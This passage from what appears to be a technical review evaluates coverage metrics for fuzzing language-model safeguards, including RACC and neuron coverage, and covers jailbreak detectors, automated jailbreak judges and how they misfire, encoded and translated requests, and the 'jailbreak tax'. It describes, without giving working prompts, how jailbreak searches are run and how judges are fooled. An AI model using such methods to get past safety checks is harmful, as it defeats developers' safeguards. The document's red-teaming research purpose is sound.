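The first three correspond to neuron coverage, top-k coverage and k-multisection coverage, and the last is adapted from surprise coverage. Pairwise coverage is similar to covering pairs of transformations in an encoding grammar. Suppose there are three directions, and one prompt activates the first two while another activates only the third. Feature coverage is 100%, but only one of the three pairs is covered, because no prompt activates the third direction together with either of the others. With 64 directions, there are 2,016 pairs.

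RACC avoids the largest computation in the older criteria because it derives its ranges and clusters from 100 prompts instead of the whole training set. The only substantial computation left is running the model once on each prompt. Once the calibration is fixed, all six scores also meet Kim, Humbatova and colleagues' requirements, because adding a prompt can't lower a score, the order of the prompts doesn't affect it, and it can't exceed 100%.

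The calibration set has only 100 prompts, which can differ from their average in at most 99 independent directions. The later directions among the 64 may therefore reflect oddities of a few prompts instead of general kinds of harm. The default 32 clusters also average only about three calibration prompts each.

The fourth step is also ambiguous. *RACC* describes the activation as a magnitude, but the formula can give a negative number. In the example above, a prompt that differs from the average by (−3, −4) would score −5 and count as inactive. Principal component analysis doesn't determine which end of a direction is positive, so the direction could equally validly be reversed, making that prompt active and the first prompt inactive. Unless the software ignores the sign, some of the scores depend on an arbitrary choice.

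### What RACC's scores should and should not reward

Wei, Zhang and colleagues designed the six criteria around three principles:

- **Insensitivity to synonyms.** Rewording a prompt that is already in the test set should not raise coverage.
- **Insensitivity to invalid inputs.** Harmless prompts should not raise it either, because they don't test whether the model refuses harmful ones.
- **Sensitivity to jailbreaks.** Prompts that get past the safeguards should raise it more than the same number of ordinary harmful prompts.

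The first and third closely match requirements that Zhou and colleagues had set for older criteria. Their other requirement was that a criterion behave consistently across models.

The method doesn't guarantee the second principle. All the calibration prompts are harmful, and step 4 subtracts their average, which removes what they have in common. This leaves mostly the differences between kinds of harm. When Wei, Zhang and colleagues looked at the prompts that scored highest on five of the directions, they found themes such as deception, weapons and self-harm. A harmless prompt on a related subject could therefore still score highly on RACC. In one example, the prompt that added most to pairwise coverage was a reasonable question about how the model protects users' data from hackers. By contrast, the harmfulness direction that Aziz and colleagues calculated in their work on low-resource languages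 is the difference between harmful and harmless prompts.

A more basic objection to the third principle is that coverage and the ability to reveal failures are different things, as Kim, Humbatova and colleagues argue about older criteria. In ordinary software, a single test that crashes a program may run very little of its code, while a large set of routine tests may run most of it and find no faults. A coverage measure that has to rise whenever a jailbreak succeeds partly measures past success, which most language-model fuzzers already use.

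For encodings, the first and third principles can conflict. The first implies that an encoded request should add no coverage, because it means the same as the original, but the third implies that it should add a lot if it gets past safeguards that stop the original. RACC's scores would depend on how the model represents the encoded text. If the hidden state is close to that of the plain request, the encoded version will look redundant even if it gets past the safeguards. If the model can't read the encoding, the hidden state may be unlike anything in the calibration set, and it is hard to predict whether that would raise the scores. A tester who wants to use RACC on encodings would first have to check that harmless encoded text doesn't raise the scores.

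### Coverage without access to the model's internals

Black-box testers can't use these measures, but they can still measure coverage of the inputs or of the outputs.

The simplest version uses a list of harm categories. SorryBench, one of the benchmarks that Wei, Zhang and colleagues used, has 44 categories, and another, ORBench-Toxic, has 10. Category coverage can mean two things:

category coverage of the tests = categories with at least one test prompt ÷ all categories

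category coverage of the failures = categories with at least one recorded jailbreak ÷ all categories

Suppose that, of the 44 categories, a tester has prompts in 33 (75%) and records jailbreaks in 11 (25%). The share with prompts describes only the test set, so it is the same for every model. The share with jailbreaks also depends on the model and the judge, and a low value can mean either that the safeguards are good or that the tests are weak.

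For an image classifier with ten labels, output coverage could be the share of labels that the tests have produced. A language model can produce any text, so the tester must first sort its answers into a few types. Maddula, for example, separated misunderstandings from refusals and harmful answers in a study of encoded requests.

Input domain coverage, which Kim, Humbatova and colleagues describe in their review of earlier work, measures the variety of test inputs without using category labels. A separate network learns to compress each input into a few numbers, and coverage is the extent to which the tests include different combinations of those numbers. The measure depends on how that network represents the inputs, so it can't show whether the tested model treats two of them differently.

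Ma and colleagues objected to judging tests by a network's outputs alone, because the results depend heavily on how representative the test data are and give no information about what happens inside the network. Two refusals look the same even if the model detected the harm in one request and failed to decode the other. White-box measures could in principle distinguish these cases.

But it isn't clear how much RACC adds when the prompts already have labels. As one check, Wei, Zhang and colleagues confirmed that its scores rose as a test set included more harm categories, but a tester with labelled prompts can count those directly. RACC may be more useful for finding patterns that the labels miss. In one case, the top prompts along a single direction were all about deception but carried two labels, "harmful" and "unethical", so someone counting categories would have treated them as two kinds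 of harm.

Category coverage is easier to compare across models because the list of categories stays the same, whereas RACC calculates a new set of directions for each model. But category coverage is much coarser. Like coverage of policy clauses, it doesn't show which encodings the tests included, and once every category has a prompt, it can't help a fuzzer decide which new inputs to keep.

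## Does higher coverage find more failures?

A tester can use a coverage measure to judge a finished set of tests, to decide which tests to run first, or to guide a search by keeping and mutating the inputs that add coverage. A measure may work for one purpose but not another. In the date-parser example, adding 2024-02-15 to a test set reveals no extra failure, but a fuzzer that keeps it is one step closer to finding the crash.

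Most experiments on neural networks have tested coverage as a measure of test set quality. In the best-controlled ones, coverage rose mainly because the inputs were new, and depended very little on whether the model got them wrong. Two small experiments on language models used coverage to guide a search, and both found more failures than a random search.

### The dispute over image models

Researchers who proposed the early criteria often supported them with the same kind of experiment. They measured coverage on a set of ordinary images, added an equal number of adversarial ones (images altered slightly to make the network misclassify them) and measured again. Coverage rose, and they took this as evidence that coverage reflects how well a test set reveals errors.

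Other researchers soon doubted this. Li and colleagues warned in 2019 that structural criteria, which count the parts of a network that the tests exercise, could be misleading. Harel-Canada and colleagues asked in 2020 whether neuron coverage is meaningful. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites both among six critical studies that found limitations such as a weak correlation between some criteria and model quality.

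Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, pointed out that the original experiments were flawed because they doubled the number of tests as well as adding errors. To see how much this mattered, they measured k-multisection coverage on an image classifier. A set of 5,000 ordinary images covered 58.53% of the sections. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised this to 63.83%, but adding 5,000 more ordinary images instead raised it to 64.50%.

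The main experiment tested whether, among test sets of the same size, those with more adversarial inputs, or more inputs that the network got wrong, had higher coverage. It covered nine combinations of network and dataset, spanning images and speech. Each combination had hundreds of test sets of 100, 500 or 1,000 inputs, with a random share of adversarial ones. The five structural criteria generally didn't show even a moderate positive correlation. One version of surprise coverage, which compares the network's behaviour on a test with its behaviour on the training data, showed at least a moderate correlation in more than half of the nine cases.

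This is a problem for anyone testing language models, because surprise coverage is among the criteria that Zhou and colleagues ruled out at that scale. Most of the criteria that remain usable are structural, and structural criteria did badly.

Supporters of coverage responded with new criteria, including NLC and causal coverage, whose designers tried to separate the effect of errors from that of extra tests. But when Ren and colleagues later tested NLC on language models, adding adversarial text to ordinary text lowered it in all 13 comparisons, since slightly altered copies of existing inputs can reduce the variation it measures.

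### Telling jailbreaks from ordinary prompts

Zhou and colleagues applied the older criteria to four open language models in 2024. They started with 1,500 ordinary prompts and added 500 prompts of one kind at a time. In the models' attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, paraphrases of existing prompts raised neuron coverage by 3.2% on average, plain harmful requests by 6.2% and jailbreak prompts by 15.2%. In the other layers, the difference between harmful requests and jailbreaks almost disappeared, with increases of 2.4% and 3.0%.

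Two of the four models had no safety training, and one of these, Pythia-12B, had the largest increase in coverage from jailbreak prompts, 24%. The increases therefore don't establish that coverage detects broken safeguards. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the unusual templates and instructions in the jailbreak prompts may be responsible. They didn't try adding 500 new ordinary prompts, or harmless requests in the same templates, so unfamiliar wording could explain much of the increase.

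The paper also describes a jailbreak detector, a small classifier that uses the number of neurons a prompt activates in each block of the model. After training on 2,500 ordinary prompts and 2,500 jailbreak prompts, its accuracy on unseen prompts averaged 93.61% across three models. This was a good result for 2024, and far better than the filters used for comparison. The detector was less reliable on one type of attack left out of the training data, catching between 77% and 88.5% of prompts. On Pythia-12B, it also flagged about 18% of the ordinary questions in a separate set.

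However, recognizing known attacks is a different task from finding new ones. A detector sorts existing prompts into two groups, while a fuzzer has to choose which of many unsuccessful prompts to change further.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ordinary prompts activate 40% to 50% of a model's neurons and known jailbreaks activate 60% to 70%. A detector with a cut-off at 55% would separate them perfectly. A fuzzer that keeps whatever activates the most neurons might still fill its pool with long, garbled prompts that activate 80% and never get past the safeguards. It could also discard a new kind of jailbreak that activates only 45%. The detector would miss that jailbreak too, because 45% is below the cut-off, and its measured accuracy would not reflect the miss because it was tested only on known attacks.

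### Neuron coverage near its ceiling

A more basic problem with neuron coverage is that a modest number of prompts can activate nearly every neuron. Wei, Zhang and colleagues measured neuron coverage on three models with about 7 billion parameters when they tested their own criteria, RACC. Their starting sets of harmful prompts already activated 99% to 100% of the neurons, so further tests could add little coverage.

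A higher threshold leaves more neurons for new inputs to activate. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, 5,000 ordinary inputs activated all the neurons of BERT, a small language model from 2018, at a threshold of 0.25, and 83% at 0.75. For Llama-2, the figures were 97% and 37%. But there is no natural threshold, and if a tester raises it until coverage looks informative, that choice largely determines the result.

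Coverage percentages from different papers aren't comparable even when the threshold is the same. For 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2 and a threshold of 0.25, Zhou and colleagues reported 51% coverage in the attention layers and 77% in the other layers, Ren and colleagues reported 97%, and Wei, Zhang and colleagues reported 99%. They used different prompts and measured coverage differently. For example, Zhou and colleagues recorded activations at the last token of each prompt, while Ren and colleagues averaged them over all the tokens.

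Saturation is particularly damaging for a fuzzer because once coverage reaches 100%, every new input looks redundant. Top-k patterns have the opposite fault of making redundant inputs look new. In one test by Wei, Zhang and colleagues, the number of patterns rose by exactly 25% whether they added harmful prompts, paraphrases, harmless prompts or successful jailbreaks.

### RACC's tests on three models

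If RACC follows its three design principles, successful jailbreaks should add the most coverage, other new harmful prompts should add less, and paraphrases and harmless prompts should add almost none. Wei, Zhang and colleagues tested this on Vicuna, Llama-2 and Qwen 2.5, using SorryBench and ORBench-Toxic. The table shows the average percentage change in coverage when they added each kind of prompt to a starting set of harmful ones. "Neuron-level" averages five older criteria, and "RACC" averages RACC's six criteria.

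| Prompts added | Neuron-level, SorryBench | RACC, SorryBench | Neuron-level, ORBench | RACC, ORBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful jailbreaks | +9.60% | +7.67% | +12.89% | +17.89% |
| Other harmful prompts | +8.75% | +5.82% | +7.90% | +11.02% |
| Paraphrases | +7.77% | +1.74% | +21.65% | +6.74% |
| Harmless prompts | +21.56% | +0.76% | +43.26% | +2.68% |

The last row is the strongest evidence against using the older criteria for safety testing. Adding ordinary instructions raised neuron-level coverage more than twice as much as adding jailbreaks did. The effect came from the criteria that still had room to rise, since neuron coverage increased by only 0.56% on SorryBench. RACC coverage hardly changed when the harmless prompts were added, but these came from a general collection of instructions, and harmless questions about weapons or hacking would have been a harder test.

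The evidence that RACC responds to jailbreaks is weaker, and several results don't follow the expected order. On SorryBench, successful jailbreaks raised safety feature coverage by 5.01%, slightly less than the 5.18% from other harmful prompts. For Vicuna on the same benchmark, jailbreaks raised coverage less than other harmful prompts did on four of the six criteria. On ORBench, paraphrases raised top-k feature coverage by 15.36%, about as much as new harmful prompts did (15.19%).

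Wei, Zhang and colleagues also varied the settings of three criteria on Vicuna. In their tables, jailbreaks added less coverage than other harmful prompts in 21 of the 24 comparisons, the same amount in two and more in one. These results contradict their claim that jailbreaks consistently added substantially more.

Chance may explain some of these reversals. Three of their tables report RACC's average for Vicuna on SorryBench at the default settings, but the advantage of jailbreaks over other harmful prompts is 4.4 percentage points in one table, 0.3 in another and 0.01 in the third. Differences of a point or two between kinds of prompt therefore mean little, but the contrast between RACC and the older criteria on harmless prompts is much too large to dismiss as chance.

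RACC did better as a measure of variety. With the number of prompts fixed at 100, its average rose by 21% when the prompts came from five harm categories instead of two, and by 52% when they came from ten, while the neuron-level average changed by −4% and +1%. But RACC's score depends on which harms the tester used to calibrate it. It was 25% lower for test sets whose categories were all missing from the calibration prompts, so prompts score lower when they involve kinds of harm that the tester hasn't thought of.

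Even a prompt set that covers every category can't show how often a model will fail in use. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) argues that error rates measured on image datasets are unreliable, however many images they contain, because dataset creators typically fill a quota for each class without choosing the images at random. Safety benchmarks have the same weakness if their creators fill each category with whatever prompts they can think of or find.

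### Errors or novelty?

Ren and colleagues included the control that was missing from Zhou and colleagues' experiment. They tested seven criteria on several language models, including BERT, T5 and Llama-2, mostly on classification tasks such as deciding whether two questions mean the same thing.

The study started with 5,000 inputs that a model classified correctly and made small changes to their spelling or wording. Some changes made the model give a wrong answer, while others left its answer correct. In one example, the model still answered correctly when "How" became "Htow" but not when "medicine" became "medicwne". The study then compared how much coverage each group of changed inputs added to that of the original inputs. If coverage reflects errors, the inputs that the model got wrong should add clearly more coverage than those it got right.

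Errors increased coverage only slightly more than harmless changes did. The abstract gives the difference as 0.32%, and the results section gives 0.28%. The table's entries work out to 0.23 percentage points, with average increases of 4.6 points from harmless changes and 4.8 from errors. With any of these figures, about 95% of the increase came simply from adding altered text.

Results for decoder-only models, the type behind most chatbots, were more promising than the averages. At the two higher thresholds, errors raised neuron coverage in these models about twice as much as harmless changes did (4.1 points compared with 1.9 at a threshold of 0.75, and 0.9 compared with 0.4 at 0.5). There was almost no difference in the other two types of model.

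The same criteria distinguished varied test sets from repetitive ones reasonably well. On classification tasks, they ranked the varied sets higher in 26 of 33 comparisons, and ranked sets with two classes above sets with one in 30 of 33. A low score can therefore indicate that a test set is repetitive, even though a high score is poor evidence that the set will reveal errors.

### Ordering tests

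Coverage might still help a tester who doesn't have time to test every prompt fully. Calculating a prompt's coverage takes one pass through the model, which is much less work than generating a full answer and having a judge read it. The tester could calculate coverage for every prompt and fully test only those that add the most coverage.

Zhou and colleagues tested a simple rule that treated a prompt as redundant if it added less coverage than the average paraphrase, and as a priority if it added more. On three models, the rule correctly sorted 84% to 91% of a mix of paraphrases and jailbreak prompts. But the paraphrases were of harmless questions, so this again mainly tested whether the rule could tell jailbreaks from ordinary prompts.

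Wei, Zhang and colleagues used a more realistic mixture in which half the prompts were useful harmful ones and the rest were either harmless or disguised repeats. They ranked batches of prompts by how much coverage each batch added, then scored the ranking at its halfway point, where a random order would score 50%. Ranking by RACC's average scored 70% on SorryBench and 67% on ORBench, while ranking by the neuron-level average scored 25% and 38%. The older neuron-level criteria did worse than chance because they favoured the prompts a tester would discard.

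A second experiment tested more directly whether coverage helps find failures. Of its prompts, 70% were failed jailbreak attempts, and the aim was to order the list so that the successful ones came early. RACC scored 0.66 and the older neuron-level criteria averaged 0.56, on a scale where a random order averages about 0.5. The first half of the list contained about 110 successful prompts when ordered by RACC and 89 when ordered by the older criteria.

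The gain is useful but varied between models. On Llama-2, RACC's three criteria for combinations of directions averaged 0.59, compared with 0.57 for the older criteria.

RACC's order also reached more harm categories by the halfway point, 37 compared with 33. But every batch contained prompts from a single category, so a tester who knew the labels could have covered all 44 categories sooner by taking one batch from each, without access to the model's internals.

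### Guiding a search

Correlation tests like those of Chen and colleagues can't show whether coverage would help a fuzzer. They measure whether high-coverage test sets contain more failures, but a fuzzer needs inputs that lead to failures later. The direct test is to run the same search with and without coverage and count the failures each version finds.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on a small scale with Llama-2-7B-Chat. They started from five jailbreak prompts and had GPT-4 write ten variants of each prompt in every round. One version of the search kept the variant that added the most coverage, while the other kept a random one. Each version produced 250 new prompts over five rounds. Zhou and colleagues reported 32 successes for the guided search and 12 for the random one.

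It is unclear whether these are running totals or the results of the fifth round alone. If they cover only the fifth round, the totals for all five rounds would be 92 and 31, so the guided search was nearly three times as productive either way. But all the prompts descended from five seeds, and variants of the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together, so a few lucky early choices could account for much of the difference.

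In a larger experiment on text classification, Ren and colleagues started with 1,000 inputs and generated 10,000 new ones by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. The guided versions kept inputs that raised coverage and mutated them further.

| Guidance | Inputs that made the model fail, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| None (random mutation) | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
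| Strong activation coverage | 1,801 |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| All three | 2,045 |

Using all three criteria raised the failure rate from 15.89% to 20.45%. That is an increase of 4.56 percentage points, or 29% more failures. The abstract gives the increase as 4.56%, and the introduction gives it as 3.35%, which doesn't match the table. Neuron coverage alone found only 15 more failures than random mutation, a difference small enough to be chance.

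Whether coverage guidance saves time depends on how quickly inputs can be generated and tested. At its observed failure rate, the random search would need about 12,870 inputs to find 2,045 failures, or 2,870 more than the guided search used. Ren and colleagues report a time of about 265 seconds for the version with all three criteria but no time for random mutation. If the 265 seconds are all extra time, random mutation would be faster for anyone who can generate and test more than about 11 inputs per second. That should be easy with a small classifier but much harder with a large chatbot and a judge, so coverage guidance may be more useful for language models than this experiment suggests.

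The count also gives every failure equal weight. Ren and colleagues don't report how many of the 2,045 inputs were variations on the same mistake. Ordinary fuzzing uses coverage largely to keep the search from returning to the same place, so a count of distinct failures would have been a better test.

Neither experiment compared coverage with past success, the signal that published language-model fuzzers usually use. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, keeping the variants that worked might have done just as well as keeping those that added coverage. RACC was designed for safety testing, but Wei, Zhang and colleagues didn't use it to guide the creation of new prompts, which is the use that matters most for fuzzing.

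### What about encoded prompts?

None of the three language-model studies describes a test on encoded prompts. Zhou and colleagues used jailbreaks based mainly on templates and instructions, and Wei, Zhang and colleagues used harmful requests in ordinary language. Ren and colleagues used misspellings, which are the closest to encoded prompts, but with models that classified text rather than refused requests. They leave newer kinds of attack, such as prompt injection, to future work.

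In their results, however, harmless changes to spelling and wording raised boundary coverage by about 20 percentage points, nearly as much as changes that caused errors. Encoded text differs from ordinary writing much more than a sentence with a typo does, so it would probably push many neurons outside their usual range even if the request was harmless or the model couldn't read it. A fuzzer guided by boundary coverage might therefore collect encodings that the model can't read.

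A fair test would use Ren and colleagues' control. The tester would give the model many requests in a single encoding that it can read, then compare the coverage added by requests that got past the safeguards with the coverage added by those the model refused. Harmless requests in the same encoding would show how much of the increase comes from the encoding itself. If the successful requests added no more than the refused ones, coverage would be measuring the unfamiliar form of the text. If they added more, the next step would be to run two fuzzers on the same encodings for the same time, one guided by coverage and one by past success, and compare how many distinct failures each found.

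## How do testers know that an encoded exchange was a real failure?

A crash is easy to recognize, but a model that doesn't refuse an encoded request hasn't necessarily done anything harmful. It may have misread the request, repeated it or replied with garbled text. Software testers call the difficulty of telling correct results from incorrect ones the oracle problem. With encodings, the tester may also have to decode the reply before anyone can judge it.

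### Three standards of failure

Suppose a chatbot must never give out a tomato soup recipe, and a tester asks for one in encoded text. Whether the reply counts as a failure depends on the standard used to judge it.

| Reply, after decoding | Standard 1: no refusal phrase | Standard 2: the model tries to comply | Standard 3: the answer works |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry, I can't share that recipe." | Safe | Safe | Safe |
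| The request, repeated in plain English | Failure | Safe | Safe |
| A recipe for apple pie | Failure | Safe | Safe |
| "Tomato the boil pan pan until" | Failure | Unclear | Safe |
| A soup recipe that leaves out the tomatoes | Failure | Failure | Safe |
| A good soup recipe | Failure | Failure | Failure |

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which audits automated judges against human labels, uses a version of the second standard. Its labellers counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if the instructions would not have worked. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) uses the third. It requires an answer to be relevant, correct, in a workable order and complete enough to use. Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues re-examined samples of answers labelled as successful jailbreaks in four public benchmarks. In three of the four,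 between 22.1% and 51.0% of the sampled answers failed this test.

Each standard suits a different purpose. A developer who wants to know whether the safeguards held should count the soup recipe without tomatoes, because the model gave a recipe instead of refusing. Someone estimating how much a jailbreak would help an attacker should not count it. An attack success rate means little unless the testers say which standard they used.

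### Refusal matching

The simplest oracle, refusal matching, searches the answer for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and records a jailbreak if it finds none. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) describes a model that was asked for an advertisement persuading children to eat laundry detergent and instead warned parents to keep detergent away from children. Refusal matching counted the warning as a jailbreak because it contained none of the listed phrases. In the paper's tests, refusal matching also misjudged every incoherent answer.

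The error from refusal matching can be large enough to reverse a ranking of methods. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried eight jailbreak methods on three open models. Translation into low-resource languages had the highest success rate of the eight by refusal matching (96.0%) and the lowest by a model judge's scoring (2.7%). The team read 50 of the answers from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Nobody had validated the model judge in this setting, so 2.7% may be too low, but most of the apparent successes on that model clearly did not answer the request.

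### Trained classifiers and model judges

A trained classifier is a model that has learned from labelled examples to sort answers into harmful and harmless. Some testers reuse moderation classifiers, which detect harmful language. These can miss a dangerous answer written in neutral words, or flag an offensive one that doesn't answer the request. HarmBench's classifier was designed to check whether an answer carries out the specific behaviour requested.

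A model judge is a general-purpose language model that receives the request, the answer and written instructions for scoring. The best-known set of instructions is StrongREJECT, which Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. They had tried to reproduce a reported 43% success rate for requests to GPT-4 in Scots Gaelic, and found the answers mostly vacuous or incoherent. StrongREJECT therefore scores both willingness and quality:

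score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The judge rates the answer from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing it is, and software rescales both ratings to a 0–1 scale. A refusal scores 0 whatever its other ratings. Any other answer scores the average of the two rescaled ratings, so an answer rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness gets (0.75 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.625.

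To test the formula, Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 answers on the same scale from 0 to 1 and took the median rating for each. In the table, bias is the average amount by which a method scored answers above the human rating, and error is the average size of the difference in either direction.

| Method | Bias | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal matching | +0.484 | 0.580 |
| OpenAI's moderation classifier | −0.161 | 0.197 |
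| HarmBench's trained classifier | +0.013 | 0.090 |
| StrongREJECT instructions with GPT-4o-mini | +0.012 | 0.077 |

Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six methods on two other sets of labelled answers, using the same model for all five that need a judge. The most accurate was JADES, which splits a request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each. It agreed with people on 92.3% of answers in one set and 95.2% in the other, and wrongly flagged 5.8% and 3.9% of the failed attempts. StrongREJECT came second on both sets, with 89.5% and 93.0%. The weakest methods asked for a single verdict. One of them was 85.5% accurate on the second set even though more than a third of the answers it flagged were not jailbreaks, because most of the answers in that set were failed attempts.

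These results depend on the model that applies the instructions. When Davis and colleagues used StrongREJECT with three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, its average error on Souly and colleagues' benchmark was 0.338, more than four times the original figure. It also gave many refusals a score well above zero. The formula gives a zero to any response the model labels a refusal, so the smaller models presumably mislabeled these.

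A confident wrong answer can also fool a good judge. Wu and colleagues collected 154 answers from models that gave deliberately false information instead of refusing. A simple model judge flagged 57.8% of them as jailbreaks, JADES flagged 79.2% and StrongREJECT 95.5%. Their own method, which checks each step against web searches, still flagged 42.2%. Nobody verified that every answer was false, so some of these flags may be correct under the third standard. In a separate test, Wu and colleagues rearranged the steps of harmless how-to guides into an order that could not work. StrongREJECT checks whether an answer is specific and convincing, which a useless answer can be, and it changed its verdict in only 1.5% of cases.

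### Judges and unfamiliar answers

Developers usually validate a judge on ordinary answers, but jailbreaks produce strange ones. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people labelled 6,642 answers from four open models under five kinds of attack. On a balanced subset, four widely used judges did only slightly better than chance on average.

To save effort, the labellers saw only answers that a version of StrongREJECT had already flagged. This left out the plain refusals that any judge would get right, so that result describes difficult cases. The published label figures are also inconsistent. The counts are 1,437 harmful answers and 5,205 harmless ones, which would make 22% of the total harmful, but the published share is 78%. If the counts are correct, nearly four in five of the flagged answers were false positives.

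In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that small changes in an answer's style could raise the share of harmful answers a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. When the researchers altered answers to deceive the judges, some judges classified every harmful answer as safe.

The judge's errors distort the final count and can also misdirect the fuzzer's search. If the judge wrongly records a success, the fuzzer keeps that input and mutates it, so the search can drift towards inputs that the judge misclassifies. The fuzzer may also discard its best seed if the judge misses a success.

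Davis and colleagues report that changing only the judge model raised one attack's success rate from 6% to 88%. But the attack also used the judge to guide its search, so each judge scored a different set of answers. *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks* (2026) avoids this problem by having four judges score the same stored answers to one kind of encoded request. By all four judges' scores, a defence reduced the success rate, but the rates differed by a factor of two to four. The judges disagreed about answers that contained working code without the harmful part. Comparisons that use the same judge throughout may therefore be more reliable than any single rate.

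Davis and colleagues propose an indirect test of whether the model complied. One model reads only the answer and reconstructs the request that the answer would satisfy. Another writes five decoy requests that are similar to the original but have a different aim. A judge then compares the reconstruction with each decoy and decides which, if either, matches the original request. The answer counts as a jailbreak if the reconstruction wins most of the comparisons. The method almost never classified a refusal as a jailbreak, but its scores for answers that fulfilled the request were too low by about 0.4 to 0.5 on average. It is therefore better suited to confirming failures than to showing that there were none.

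### Errors that decoding adds

Many encoded prompts ask the model to reply in the same encoding. If the tester doesn't decode the reply, refusal matching would count every refusal as a jailbreak. In the next-letter cipher used earlier, for example, "Sorry" becomes "Tpssz", which no list of English refusal phrases contains. A model judge that can't read the cipher might make the opposite mistake and mark every reply as safe.

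Software can reverse an invertible encoding exactly, but models make mistakes when they write in one. Suppose the correct reply is "Paris", which becomes "Qbsjt" when each letter is shifted forward by one, and the model writes "Qbsjs". Exact decoding gives "Parir", so the tester can see the error. A language model used as the decoder might silently correct it to "Paris". This does little harm in a short answer, but in a long technical answer the decoder could add knowledge that the tested model didn't provide.

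According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic tried to keep decoding from changing the answers when it graded its human testers' results. One model decided whether each answer needed decoding and wrote instructions for decoding it. A second model followed the instructions and was told not to add, remove or correct any content. A judge then scored the plain text. This is a sensible precaution, but the second model could still have changed the content.

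Errors at separate stages also compound. If decoding preserves the harmful content of 95% of real failures and the judge catches 90% of those, the whole process catches 85.5% of real failures (0.95 × 0.90), assuming the two kinds of error are independent.

Testers can check the judge with harmless requests in the same encoding, because any jailbreak it reports among them is a false positive. When Zhang and colleagues applied a yes-or-no judge to harmless requests in plain text, it labeled 61% to 70% of the answers as jailbreaks. They therefore reported refusal rates instead of attack success rates. They also checked whether each model could decode an encoding, and whether replies that only echoed the encoded text were distorting the results. Of seven encodings, only two passed both checks on more than one model. With one of those two, one model still refused every request, harmless or harmful,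 because it couldn't decode them.

### A worked example: 109 reports, 9 failures

False positives matter most when real failures are rare. Suppose a fuzzer runs 10,000 trials, of which 10 are real failures. The judge correctly flags 90% of the real failures and wrongly flags 1% of the other trials.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Other trials | about 100 | about 9,890 | 9,990 |
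| Total | about 109 | about 9,891 | 10,000 |

The judge is right about 99% of the trials, yet only 9 of the 109 failures it reports, or 8%, are real. Its false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.09% for even half of the reported failures to be real. The number of trials is realistic, since one attack in *A Coin Flip for Safety* made up to 10,000 attempts per request. The 1% rate may be too high if most of the answers are plain refusals, and too low if most are garbled.

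The share of reports that are real also depends on how common failures are. If 1,000 of the 10,000 trials were real failures, the same judge would flag 900 of them and 90 others, so 91% of its reports would be real. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects attack success rates by multiplying them by this share. That is reasonable if the tester measures the share separately for each attack and model, but a share measured on an attack that often works would greatly overstate the success rate of one that rarely does.

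Another approach, which *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) develops further, is to build the judge's error rates into the estimate. In its simplest form, the correction is:

true failure rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

In the example, this gives (1.09% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%) = 0.1%, or 10 failures, which is correct. But the result is very sensitive to the false-positive rate. A tester who believed the rate was 0.9% would estimate 21 failures, and one who believed it was 1.1% would get a negative number. Measuring a 1% rate to within a tenth of a percentage point, with 95% confidence, would take about 38,000 hand-labelled safe answers.

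Reading the 109 flagged answers by hand is much easier and would identify nine of the ten real failures. A second judge could shorten the list first. If it had the same error rates as the first judge and its errors were independent, about eight real failures and one false positive would remain. In practice, two language models are likely to misjudge some of the same answers, so the improvement would be smaller.

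### The jailbreak tax

Even a perfect judge of compliance can't show whether a jailbreak has made the model less capable. Souly and colleagues tested 37 jailbreaks for this effect, using forbidden requests on a model without safety training and ordinary exam questions on GPT-4o. The models would have answered these without a jailbreak, so willingness to answer couldn't explain a difference in quality. The jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals tended to produce the worst answers.

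Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this loss and gave a formula for it in *The Jailbreak Tax*. It is hard to check whether a harmful answer is correct, so they used mathematics and multiple-choice biology questions with known answers, and made models refuse them through an added instruction in some tests and training in others. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded school mathematics problems to include alarming subjects, which triggered the model's existing safety training. As a control, they reworded the same problems with unicorns and magic potions to check that the strange wording alone didn't cause errors.

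They defined the tax as a share of the model's normal accuracy:

jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak) ÷ normal accuracy

Accuracy under the jailbreak counts only the questions that the model answered, so refusals don't affect it.

The eight methods tested differed widely in how much they reduced accuracy. PAIR, the prompt-rewriting method, reduced accuracy on school mathematics by up to 92%. Filling the prompt with examples of compliant answers reduced it very little, as did retraining the model to answer. On the alarming mathematics problems, PAIR and a similar method got an answer from Claude 3.5 Haiku more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%. A high success rate is therefore weak evidence that the answers are good.

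Translation was the closest of these methods to an encoding. On the hardest mathematics problems, it reduced the accuracy of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters by more than 40%. The drop in accuracy was about the same across Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters for most methods, and it wasn't clearly larger on harder problems.

### Does the tax shrink as models improve?

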